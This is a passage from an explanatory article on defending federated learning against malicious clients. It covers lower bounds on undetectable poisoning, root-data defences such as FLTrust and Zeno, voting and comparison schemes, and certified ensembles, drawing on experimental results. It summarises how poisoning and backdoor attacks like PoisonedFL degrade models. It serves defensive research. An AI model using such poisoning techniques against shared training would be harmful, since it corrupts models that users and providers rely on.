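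| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

Centred clipping limits how far any update can lie from an initial guess at the average, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Plain averaging performed best against an attack that no detector could recognise. With averaging, the five copies raise one client's weight from 5 to 24 percent, but the other clients still contribute. Krum picks a single update, so it can ignore most of the digits.

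Some of the gap between the columns may come from the varied data rather than the attack. In another experiment, with no attacker, some digits were much rarer than others and the clients' data differed. Taking the median of each parameter gave 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with 98.8 percent for plain averaging.

An attack can therefore evade detection without doing much damage. In the benchmark of 15 attacks described earlier, copying an honest update lowered accuracy by less than 6 points on average on either dataset. A server that can see individual updates could also look for exact duplicates. The lower bound would still hold, because the malicious clients in the proof don't copy anyone.

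### An older limit on learning from bad examples

Learning theorists had found a similar limit long before federated learning existed. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples, some of which an adversary has replaced with anything it likes. For almost any kind of rule the learner might want to learn, they proved that it can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the malicious share of the examples is below

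ε / (1 + ε).

For 90 percent accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the malicious share has to stay below 9.1 percent.

This proof also uses two explanations for the same data. Suppose a spam filter trains on 110 messages labelled as spam, made up of 90 obvious spam messages, ten job offers and ten invoices. Ten of the labels are malicious. Perhaps the job offers are real spam and the attacker added the invoices, or perhaps the reverse is true. The messages labelled as legitimate also include 90 obvious cases, ten job offers and ten invoices. However the filter classifies the job offers and invoices, under one explanation it will misjudge a tenth of the real spam or a tenth of the legitimate messages.

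Deliberate errors limit learning much more than random ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many algorithms can learn to arbitrarily high accuracy when chance flips each label independently, as long as the probability of a flip is clearly below one half. When an adversary chooses the errors, the lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee is roughly the share of examples that are malicious.

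This limit alone would make a 5-point loss unavoidable only if about 4.8 percent of the examples were malicious. At the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, 0.01 to 0.1 percent, it would account for at most about 0.1 points. But it is a lower limit on the loss a learner can guarantee, so an ordinary learner could lose much more.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner can come close to this limit if it knows how the inputs are distributed. The learner can then guarantee an error of at most η + ε, where η is the share of corrupted examples and ε shrinks as the dataset grows. For each rule that might be true, it calculates how much of the data an attacker would have had to corrupt to produce the dataset. The proof does not limit how long the learner can take to compute this.

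*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) considers a learner that has a separate clean sample of unlabeled inputs. The optimal error is still η + ε, so this sample does not remove the part of the error caused by corruption.

All these results assume that some rule of the kind being learned labels every genuine example correctly, so the attainable error is known to be zero. A provider with a next-word model doesn't know the attainable error, so even an optimal learner from this theory would not show how much accuracy the model had lost.

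### When half the clients are malicious

If half the clients may be malicious, the possible error has no upper limit. Suppose five clients report a = 0 and five report a = 5. Either group could be the honest one, so the best x could be 0 or 5. The attacker could have reported 5 million instead of 5, and the server would still have no reason to prefer either group.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this limit that also covers smaller groups of attackers. If m of n users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model is closer to the honest users' average than m/(n − m) times the largest difference between two honest users. With two malicious users among ten and a largest difference of 5, that distance is 1.25. If half or more of the users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee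 that the distance stays within any fixed multiple of the largest difference.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also proved that false data can do as much harm as false updates in the systems they studied. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen result with updates that converge, some false dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that result. A provider would therefore face the same limits even if it ensured that every client ran the training software correctly. That matters for designs like Google's newer one, in which a malicious phone can falsify only its data. But the proof covers systems that also give each user a personal model, and it assumes bowl-shaped losses. Deep neural networks generally don't meet its conditions, though training only a network's last layer can.

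Heterogeneity can make training break down well before half the clients are malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe it with two numbers. G² measures the differences between honest gradients that remain at the best shared model, and B² measures how much further they grow as the average gradient grows. They proved that with m malicious clients among n, no algorithm can guarantee an extra loss below

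(1 / 8μ) × m / (n − (2 + B²)m) × G²,

and that no guarantee at all is possible once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²). With two malicious clients among ten, the middle factor is 1/3 if B² = 0 and 1 if B² = 2. At B² = 3 the denominator reaches zero, so two clients out of ten are enough to remove every guarantee.

Allouah and colleagues found a similar early breakdown in an experiment with handwritten digits. Each of the ten honest clients had examples of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious clients joined them. The experiment tested four robust aggregation rules, each strengthened by first mixing similar updates together. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

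### How close defences can get to the limit

Newer proofs show that the best defences come close to these lower bounds. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the error into a part that shrinks with more computation and a part that never disappears. For losses that are not bowl-shaped, as in most neural networks, their method reduces the permanent part to within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. For an aggregation rule of a given quality, this minimum, measured as the size of the remaining gradient, is proportional to ζ√δ.

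*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for the more general description of heterogeneity with G and B. Honest updates also vary by chance, because clients usually calculate each step from only a few examples, and the paper finds that this variation adds to the permanent error. Clients can remove this added error by sending a running average of their recent gradients, but the error caused by heterogeneity remains.

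Privacy protection raises the minimum further. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for systems that hide whether any particular client took part. The bound's privacy term grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients. Both this term and the term caused by attackers are zero when G is zero.

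### Ways around the limit

The lower bounds vanish if all honest clients have the same data. Their exact gradients are then identical, so as long as honest clients are in the majority, any client that sends something else can be identified. However, identical data would remove much of the reason for federated learning. Xiang and colleagues point out that attackers also become easy to identify if the data differ but the honest clients share the same best model.

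A weaker condition is redundancy, which *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) sets out for a system of n clients, of which up to m are malicious. An algorithm can find the honest clients' exact best model if and only if every group of n − m clients, all reporting honestly, has the same best model as each of its subgroups of at least n − 2m. With ten clients and two attackers, every group of eight must have the same best model as any six or more of its members. The ten-client example fails this condition because the six clients with a = 0 have their best model at 0, but adding the two with a = 5 moves it to 1.25.

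Redundancy is plausible when many sensors measure the same thing. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the researchers who introduced the condition believe it occurs naturally in many applications. But measurement noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve. An approximate version of the condition allows a correspondingly approximate answer. A provider also cannot easily check whether its own clients' data meets the condition, because if the groups disagree, the data may lack redundancy or some clients may be lying.

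A model that is flexible enough may avoid the conflict between clients. Suppose the two unusual clients in the example write in a dialect, and the model can recognise it and use a separate parameter for it. The model can then set one parameter to 0 and the other to 5. Honest clients get a loss of 0 whether all ten clients are honest or two are malicious, because in the malicious case the second parameter applies only to a dialect that nobody uses.

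Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one model fits every honest client's data perfectly, the honest clients' gradients shrink to zero as training approaches that model, and an attacker who keeps pushing in another direction stands out more and more. Training can then reach the true optimum if the share of malicious clients is small enough for the amount of heterogeneity. They consider such a perfect fit realistic for modern neural networks, which often have enough parameters to fit all their training data.

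This condition is harder to meet in a keyboard app. If one person finishes "see you" with "tomorrow" and another with "later", no single model can predict both with certainty from those two words. The theorem also concerns the loss on the clients' training data. A model that fits those data perfectly can still make mistakes on new inputs, so the provider can't use the theorem to determine what accuracy to expect.

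Trusted data would help the server distinguish between the two explanations. In the ten-client example, a clean, representative sample from the users would show whether about a fifth of them really need x = 5. Ruan and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data and note that methods using such data fall outside their theory, so their lower bounds don't apply to those methods.

### Can someone prove that a model is near the best?

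Learning theorists have studied how to check that a model is nearly as good as any other of its kind without repeating the training. This problem is very close to the provider's. The difficult part is ruling out that a much better model exists that nobody has found.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, which *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops further. A powerful but untrusted prover learns a model and then answers questions from a much weaker verifier. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier that its model is close to the best, and a dishonest prover should almost never get a poor model accepted. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), the aim is for the verifier to need fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn a good model alone.

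An interactive proof protects the verifier from a dishonest trainer, but a provider under attack runs the training itself and can't trust the data. The verifier needs its own access to examples, and if these come from the same clients, the attacker can corrupt them too. In the ten-client example, a correct proof could establish that x = 1 is the best value for the ten reports, even if two of them were false. With clean examples, the proof would be meaningful, and the provider might need fewer of them than it needs for training. The protocols in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* are for certain classes of simple true-or-false functions, so they are far from certifying a keyboard model.

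Many algorithms find a near-optimal model only if the data have a certain structure, such as a bell-shaped distribution. In testable learning, the learner first checks whether the dataset has enough of this structure, and guarantees a near-optimal model only if the check succeeds. Success does not show that the data are free of poison, because poisoned data can pass the check too.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) connects this approach to learning from corrupted data. Its algorithms look for a part of the dataset that is structured enough to learn from, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole dataset. They don't assume that a rule fits the clean labels perfectly, so they are closer to a provider's situation than results that do. They can achieve the best error possible under contamination, but this is not the same as the error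 that would have been possible without it. The method therefore limits the damage from poisoning, but the provider still can't observe the accuracy it could have reached with clean data.

### What worst-case bounds leave open

A lower bound shows that some combination of clients and attackers defeats every algorithm. It doesn't show that a typical attacker would choose that attack or that a typical group of clients would be vulnerable to it. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that practical attackers are usually weaker than those in the theory, though a defence that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones.

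The bounds can also be very small. If ζ² stays at 5 but only one client in 10,000 is malicious, δζ²/8 falls from 0.125 to 0.00006. The matching upper bounds are then somewhat reassuring, because they limit the harm whether or not a detector could recognise the attack. But they hold only up to constant factors, and they assume that all clients take part in every round. If only 25 phones take part in a round, a single malicious phone makes up 4 percent of them.

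The theory matches experiments better in some cases than in others. Allouah and colleagues describe earlier lower bounds for varied data as "essentially vacuous" because the bounds were so far from experimental results. Their own upper bound tracked the measured loss in a simple regression task when few clients were malicious, but when more than a quarter were, it predicted an error larger than the loss before training began. The bound also applies to loss, not accuracy.

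Worst-case reasoning also ignores how likely an attack is. Suppose the provider in the ten-client example thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the two unusual clients are malicious. It would minimise its expected loss by choosing x = 0.99, but it would choose 0.5 if it guarded equally against both explanations. As with a low accuracy score, the provider needs outside knowledge to tell whether the reports should change that probability.

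The provider also cannot calculate the bound for its own system from the reports alone, because ζ² refers only to honest clients. In the ten-client example, the average squared difference between honest gradients is 4 if everyone is honest and 0 if two clients are malicious. The provider would have to know which clients were honest before it could calculate how much damage an undetectable attack could do.

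## Can trusted data on the server supply the missing baseline?

A server that holds some trusted data does not have to rely only on what the clients send. Researchers call this data a root dataset, meaning a small set of examples that the provider collects itself and keeps free of poison. It can help the provider overcome the limits just described by checking whether unusual updates reflect what real users need.

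Trusted data can therefore help the server reject harmful updates, but they help much less with the harder task of finding out how accurate the model would have been without an attack.

### Testing the model with and without each update

Fang, Cao and colleagues proposed the most direct use of trusted data in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). For each client, the server computes the next model with and without that client's update and tests both versions on its own examples. Error-rate rejection drops the clients whose updates raise the error rate most, and loss-based rejection does the same with the loss. The provider has to decide in advance how many clients to drop.

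They tried both on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 trusted examples. The attacker designed its updates to defeat either Krum or trimmed averaging. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack aimed at Krum | Attack aimed at trimmed averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed averaging | 88% | 85% | 77% |
| with error-rate rejection | 88% | 83% | 79% |
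| with loss-based rejection | 88% | 82% | 88% |
| Median | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| with error-rate rejection | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| with loss-based rejection | 87% | 80% | 87% |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack aimed at trimmed averaging. Under the other attack, the model was 3 points less accurate with loss-based rejection than with the same aggregation rule alone. Fang and colleagues explain that the tests sometimes remove honest updates.

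Error-rate rejection did worse, probably because 100 examples are too few. The error rate can change only in steps of 1 percentage point, and a single update among 100 will often not change any answer. The loss, however, also changes with small shifts in the model's confidence.

### Scoring updates by the improvement they bring

Zeno, a rule by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, applies each update to the current model separately. An update's score is

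loss before the update − loss after it − ρ × (length of the update)²,

where ρ is a small constant that penalises large changes. The server drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

In the earlier example, Multi-Krum kept two malicious updates of 0 and discarded two of the five honest ones (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8). Suppose the parameter is now 0, the loss on the server's data is ½(1 − x)², and ρ is 0.1. The malicious updates score 0 and the honest ones score between 0.09 and 0.42, with the unusual client E scoring highest. Zeno drops the two malicious updates and averages the honest ones, which gives 0.36.

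The result depends on the server's data. If it contained nothing like E's dialect, the loss on that data might be lowest at x = 0.3 instead of 1. E's score would then be −0.14, the lowest of all. Zeno would drop E and one malicious client, and the average would fall to 0.20.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and the server drew only four images per round to score the updates. It drew these images after the updates arrived, so an attacker could not tailor its updates to them. Without faulty clients, Zeno learned as fast as plain averaging. It also did better than the median and Krum when most clients were faulty.

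Zeno's theoretical guarantee needs only one honest client, but it assumes that the server's samples represent the whole task. The paper's example of clients with different data is volunteer computing, in which the server holds the entire training dataset and hands out parts of it. Such a server could train a clean model itself and measure the attainable accuracy, but a federated provider can't because it doesn't have the full dataset.

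*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) scores each client separately on every class and gives more weight to classes on which the model does badly. At the initial setting, a class with twice the average loss counts 2³ = 8 times as much. This can protect honest clients with rare data. In one test, 70 percent of clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Under most other rules, the model learned almost nothing about those two classes, but under FedVal it learned them.

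With FedVal, the model also kept learning when 80 percent of clients were malicious, while Multi-Krum and loss-based rejection failed at 40 percent. On CIFAR-10, one trusted image per class was enough to stop an untargeted attack, though Valadi and colleagues recommend ten. However, they scaled the malicious updates to do as much damage as possible. An attack that lowers accuracy by a few points over a whole run would be harder to recognise from so few images.

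### Comparing directions with FLTrust

FLTrust, from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, does not test any client's model. Instead, the server trains on the root dataset as if it were a client and obtains its own update, g₀. It then processes each client's update gᵢ in three steps:

1. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two updates, cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The client's trust score is TSᵢ = max(cᵢ, 0).
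2. It rescales the client's update to the length of its own: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust: g = (TS₁ḡ₁ + … + TSₙḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ).

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Client's update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
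| (−3, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The aggregate is [1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)] / 1.6 = (0.85, 0.30). A plain average of the three original updates would be (−0.13, 0.27), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 root examples and 20 percent of clients malicious. They used several untargeted attacks, including one adapted to FLTrust. The table shows the accuracy under the most damaging attack.

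| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Trimmed averaging, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, evenly divided | 96% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| MNIST, unevenly divided | 96% | 95% | 94% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 89% | 86% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 82% | 80% | 28% |
| Phone movement sensors | 97% | 96% | 95% | 64% |
| Tissue images | 90% | 90% | 87% | 45% |

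This test is stronger than many because it uses a range of datasets. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 percent used only MNIST.

FLTrust limited the damage. On CIFAR-10, the worst attack left trimmed averaging 56 points below the accuracy that plain averaging reached without an attack, but left FLTrust only 4 points below it. Half of that 4-point loss came from FLTrust itself and half from the attack. A provider that saw only the final accuracy of 80 percent could not work out either part, even with a root dataset.

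### How good must the root data be?

Trusted data remove one source of permanent error but introduce another. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, analyse a rule that, like FLTrust, favours clients who agree with a trusted gradient. They assume that the squared distance between the trusted gradient and the honest clients' average gradient is at most η₀ + η₁ × (length of the honest average)², with η₁ below 1. In the version without compression, the part of their error bound that remains after long training with small steps is

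2η₀ / (1 − η₁).

This permanent part now depends on how well the root data represent the clients, and no longer on the clients' heterogeneity. Suppose all ten clients in the earlier example are honest, so the best x is 1. If the root data contain only half the right share of the two unusual clients' dialect, the best x for the root data is 0.5, and η₀ is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. But the provider can't calculate η₀ without knowing the honest clients' average, so it still can't tell how far its model is from the best one.

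Experiments also show that it matters how representative the root dataset is. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of it from a single class. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where an even share would be 10 percent per class.

| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Attack adapted to FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

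With the bias at 40 percent, accuracy in a run without an attack was still the usual 82 percent, but an attack could now lower it by 9 points. A provider that tested its root dataset only in a clean run would have had no warning of this. *XFED* (2026) repeated the test on the Purchase shopping records and also found that biased root data made FLTrust less accurate and easier to attack.

The dataset can be small if the task is simple. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough and that using up to 500 helped only slightly. But 100 random examples have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no examples from a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. FLTrust could then ignore honest clients from that group. In the two-parameter example, a client that sent (0, 1) because its data concerned only the second parameter would receive a trust score of 0.

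Harder tasks may need many more examples. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) used between 2,000 and 6,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. Its method, BR-DRAG, also takes a reference direction from root data. With 5 percent of those data corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. When the root data lacked three classes, BR-DRAG still did better than FLTrust with all the classes. Some methods are therefore less sensitive to imperfect data than FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge may fail if its root dataset is poisoned.

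Another response is to judge similar clients together. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) moves the trust calculation from the central server to intermediate computers, each of which serves a group of clients with similar data. Rassou and Gonzalez report an improvement of more than 50 percent over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under two untargeted attacks. But the provider then needs a trustworthy reference for every group and must know which clients belong together.

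### Small harms over many rounds

All these methods evaluate an update by its effect in the current round, but an attacker can spread the damage over the whole run. If an attack lowers accuracy by 5 points over 3,000 rounds, the average loss is 0.0017 points per round, or one extra mistake in 60,000 test examples. An error rate measured on 100 examples could not show a change that small.

Even with unlimited test data, a one-round comparison can greatly understate the harm. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1. In each round, the honest clients close a tenth of the remaining distance, and the malicious clients push the parameter back by 0.005. The parameter settles at 0.95, where the honest step of 0.1 × 0.05 equals the push. If the server computes the next model without the malicious updates, it gets 0.955. The comparison therefore shows a difference of 0.005, but training without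 the attackers from the start would have ended 0.05 higher, ten times the measured difference. If the honest clients closed only a hundredth of the distance per round, a push of 0.0005 would cause the same final error, and the comparison would understate it a hundredfold.

To see the full difference, the server would have to keep training without the suspected clients for many rounds. It would also have to guess which clients to leave out, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 clients out of 100.

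Trust scores have a similar weakness. Suppose 100 honest clients each have a trust score of 0.5 and 20 malicious clients each have 0.05. The attacker controls about 2 percent of the total weight. If its updates always point the same way, they move the model by about 2 percent of the server's step length per round. Over 3,000 rounds, that adds up to about 60 steps unless the honest updates correct it.

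PoisonedFL exploits this kind of build-up by always pushing the model in one direction. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 96.6 to 11.4 percent on MNIST and from 65.2 to 11.2 percent on CIFAR-10. *XFED*, however, reports that FLTrust withstood all the leading attacks the paper considered when the root data were representative. FLTrust's success therefore depends on both the attack and the root data, and Cao and colleagues had warned that stronger attacks might exist.

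In the PoisonedFL experiments, FLTrust also lost much accuracy on Purchase without any attack. It reached 78.6 percent, while plain averaging reached 91.3 percent. Purchase has 100 classes in this experiment, so a small root dataset may contain too few examples of each to give a reliable direction. A provider that used only FLTrust could not observe this 12.7-point loss either.

### Why root data give a floor

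The provider can also use its trusted data to test the shared model, but this measures only the accuracy of the model it has. Fang and colleagues tried a more favourable procedure on MNIST, keeping the most accurate model from any round. With trimmed averaging, the best model reached 94 percent accuracy without an attack and 88 percent under one. Although the attack was active in every round, the training error fell steadily until the end, so the provider would have had no sudden rise to investigate.

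Training a separate model on the root data alone gives a clean comparison. With 100 root examples from MNIST, Cao and colleagues reached 79 percent accuracy this way. Federated training uses far more data and should do better, so 79 percent is a reasonable floor for its accuracy. The following results are for plain averaging on the same unevenly divided MNIST data.

| Attack | Accuracy | Loss (points) | Below the 79% floor? |
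|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0 | No |
| Wrong labels | 94% | 2 | No |
| Aimed at Krum | 90% | 6 | No |
| Adapted to FLTrust | 87% | 9 | No |
| Aimed at trimmed averaging | 72% | 24 | Yes |

The floor would let the provider detect only the last attack. The provider could raise the floor by collecting more root data, but with enough to approach 96 percent accuracy, it would have little need for the clients.

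The provider could also train on 25, 50 and then 100 root examples and extrapolate the learning curve. Poisoned updates would not affect this curve, as they could a curve from the federated run. But the MNIST training set has 60,000 examples, so the provider would have to extrapolate to 600 times as much data as it had tried. The prediction would also be for centralized training, and federated training is often less accurate than that when data varies across clients.

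### Where would trusted data come from?

The provider may lack representative data for the same reason it chose federated learning. A keyboard company that isn't allowed to read its users' messages can't put a random sample of them on its server. *FL-OA* (2026) objects that requiring a clean root dataset limits the use of such defences in practice. An earlier proposal lets an outside auditor hold the data, but *FL-OA* points out that these data still differ from the data on the devices.

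Providers can collect their own data as a substitute for users' data. According to Cao and colleagues, Google had employees type with Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. For a task such as recognising digits, a provider can pay people to label examples. But employees may write differently from other users, and a provider cannot easily measure the difference without seeing the users' messages.

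*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the trusted data could come from what the server had before the federation began, or from a trusted client that temporarily acts as the server. The method needs only one honest client besides the server. In a federation of hospitals, one hospital could be the trusted client, though its data would reflect its own patients and equipment.

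*Federated Art Chase* shows how a provider might already have suitable data. Its model first learned to recognise sketches through central training on 40,000 images, and ten clients then continued the training on their own images. The server kept 1,000 central images as a root dataset for FLTrust. When 30 percent of clients were malicious, FLTrust cut a backdoor's success rate from 21.9 to 1.8 percent without a measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. It gave no protection when every client was malicious, and the experiments did not include untargeted attacks.

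The same experiment shows how a test on server data can miss what the clients contribute. Without an attack, federated training raised accuracy on the clients' own training images from 90.3 to 91.5 percent, while accuracy on images from the server's original collection stayed at about 97.6 percent. If an attack had cancelled the gain on the clients' images, the test on the server's images could have given almost the same result.

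## Can another model serve as the comparison?

Even without a clean run, the provider could compare its new model with the one already in service, the previous round's model, models trained on separate groups of clients, or one retrained without the clients it suspects. Such a comparison reveals the accuracy loss only if the attack did not affect the other model and the two would be about equally accurate without the attack.

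### The model already in service

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes how providers usually launch a federated model. Engineers check it by hand and then run a live A/B test, in which some phones receive the new model while others keep the old one. For a keyboard such as Gboard, the provider can count how often people in each group accept the suggested word. If the new model does better, the provider releases it in stages, so that it can withdraw a faulty model before everyone receives it.

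An A/B test is a randomised experiment because the provider chooses at random which phones get which model. With enough users, it is also very precise. If each model makes a million independent predictions and gets about 80 percent right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points.

However, the test measures the gap between the new model and the old one. If the old model's accuracy is B, then under an attack the result is

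A₁ − B = (A₀ − B) − L.

The new model therefore wins whenever the attack removes less than the honest improvement. In each of these cases the attack costs 5 points.

| Situation | Old model | New model could have reached | New model reached | A/B test result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old model is weak | 78% | 85% | 80% | +2 |
| The attack also affected the old model | 80% | 86% | 81% | +1 |
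| The old model is strong and clean | 84% | 85% | 80% | −4 |

The first case could arise when federated learning replaces an older method. People expect an improvement and see one, so they have no reason to look further. In the second case, the same attackers took part in both runs, and the test correctly measures a 1-point improvement from one damaged model to another.

Only the third case produces a warning. The provider would then keep the old model, so its users would lose the 1 point they might have gained instead of the full 5. A/B tests thus limit the harm even when nobody works out the cause. But an attacker who spoils every new model could hold the service at 84 percent for years, and the engineers might conclude that they had reached the limit of their data.

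### The previous round's model

A provider can make the same comparison during training, after every round. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed that clients do this on their own data, which are more varied than anything the server is likely to hold. With the settings they preferred, a round ends as follows:

1. The server combines the updates and sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the last 21 models it accepted.
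2. Each client tests the models on its own examples and calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next.
3. If the latest change looks unlike the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model.
4. If at least five clients vote to reject it, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

The clients judge only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation.

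Andreina and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550. In the main comparison, the clients caught every attack, and they wrongly rejected 2 to 3 percent of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. A server that relied on its own data wrongly rejected 11 to 19 percent on CIFAR-10, so the clients' data helped. When the settings called for a history of about half as many earlier models, the clients missed every attack on FEMNIST.

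These attacks were much easier to notice than a slow untargeted one. On CIFAR-10 the attacker planted a backdoor that made the model classify cars against a striped background as birds, and on FEMNIST the attacker made the model misread one whole class of characters. The attacker poisoned only three of the 50 rounds, so most of the models in the history came from clean rounds. If an attacker does a little damage in every round, the history contains the same damage and the latest change looks normal. The damage in any one round would also be far too small for a phone to measure on its owner's data.

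The method also needs a fairly stable model, because error rates change too quickly at the start of training. In one experiment, Andreina and colleagues turned the method on only after about 500 rounds. Backdoors planted before then faded quickly, which they found reassuring. But an untargeted attack that continued throughout training would not need its early damage to last.

### Clients that lie about the model

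Malicious clients can also vote, and under a quorum of five, any five of them can veto a good model. If 20 percent of all clients are malicious, ten randomly chosen voters will include at least five malicious ones in about 3.3 percent of rounds, or 98 rounds in 3,000. Each veto wastes a round of work but does no lasting damage.

Votes in favour of a poisoned model are more dangerous. Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and adjusted their updates to pass it. The server and clients together still caught all of these attacks, but in the worst cases only about half of the ten clients noticed anything wrong. If even one of the clients that noticed had lied, the poisoned model could have been accepted.

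Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote can tolerate three liars among ten clients if half of the honest clients misjudge the model, but this leaves almost no margin. Three or four of the seven honest clients would vote to reject a poisoned model, so the quorum for rejection could be no higher than four. It could be no lower, because the three liars could then veto good models by themselves. With a quorum of four, the liars would need only one honest false alarm to veto a good model.

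Sending the history also uses a lot of bandwidth. Each selected client has to download about 200 megabytes, which Andreina and colleagues think compression could reduce to 20. A phone that takes part only two or three times in a training run would have to download nearly the whole history each time.

*Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the model each client trained in the previous round as the comparison. The client tests that model and the new shared model on a few examples of its own. It raises an alarm unless the shared model is at least 4 points more accurate, and after an alarm it continues training from its own model.

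When clients raise alarms, the server tests their models on 100 trusted examples and, where necessary, tests the other clients' models too. If the best model from the clients that raised no alarm does about as well as the best from those that did, the server treats the alarms as false. It rejects a client whose model scores at least 10 points below the best, or whose update differs in direction from the best client's by more than 90 degrees.

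On Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, four of which reversed their updates, Siren reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 91.5 percent without an attack. When the four trained on wrong labels instead, it reached 90.6 percent. Even with eight malicious clients, accuracy stayed at 84 percent or higher. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining drop in accuracy to having only two honest clients' data to learn from.

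These thresholds are too coarse to catch a loss of a few points, though. A malicious client whose model is 5 points worse than the best one passes the server's accuracy test. The alarm also depends on whether a client benefits from the shared model, not on how much it should benefit. Suppose a client's own model scores 70 percent, the poisoned shared model scores 80, and an honest shared model would have scored 85. The client sees a gain of 10 points and raises no alarm. An honest client with rare data may raise a false alarm, because its own model can beat a good shared one.

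*CoSIFL* (2025) uses a similar alarm but also lets a client compare the model with "an expected baseline". This would reveal a small loss in accuracy if the client knew what to expect, but the provider lacks that information.

### Models trained on separate groups

Models trained side by side on separate groups of clients give a better comparison, because an attacker can poison only the models whose groups contain its clients. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a guarantee. The server assigns clients to groups by a hash of their user IDs, trains a separate federated model for each group, and decides each prediction by a vote among the models.

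Suppose 100 clients form 20 groups of five, and five clients are malicious. In the worst case each is in a different group, which leaves at least 15 clean groups. The five poisoned models can each take one vote from the right answer and give it to a wrong one. For two photographs of cats, the result could be:

| Votes without an attack | Votes in the worst case | Prediction in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
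| 16 cat, 4 dog | 11 cat, 9 dog | Cat |
| 14 cat, 6 dog | 9 cat, 11 dog | Dog |

Each malicious client can reduce the lead by at most two votes, so m malicious clients cannot change a prediction whose lead is more than 2m, whatever they send. Cao and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the ensemble's prediction is correct and m malicious clients cannot change it. They also prove that no larger guarantee is possible without further assumptions about how the groups train.

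On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups and 100 of the clients malicious, certified accuracy was 81 percent when the data were evenly divided and about 74 percent when they were not. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious. These figures are lower bounds that hold against every possible attack, so accuracy under any real attack would probably be higher.

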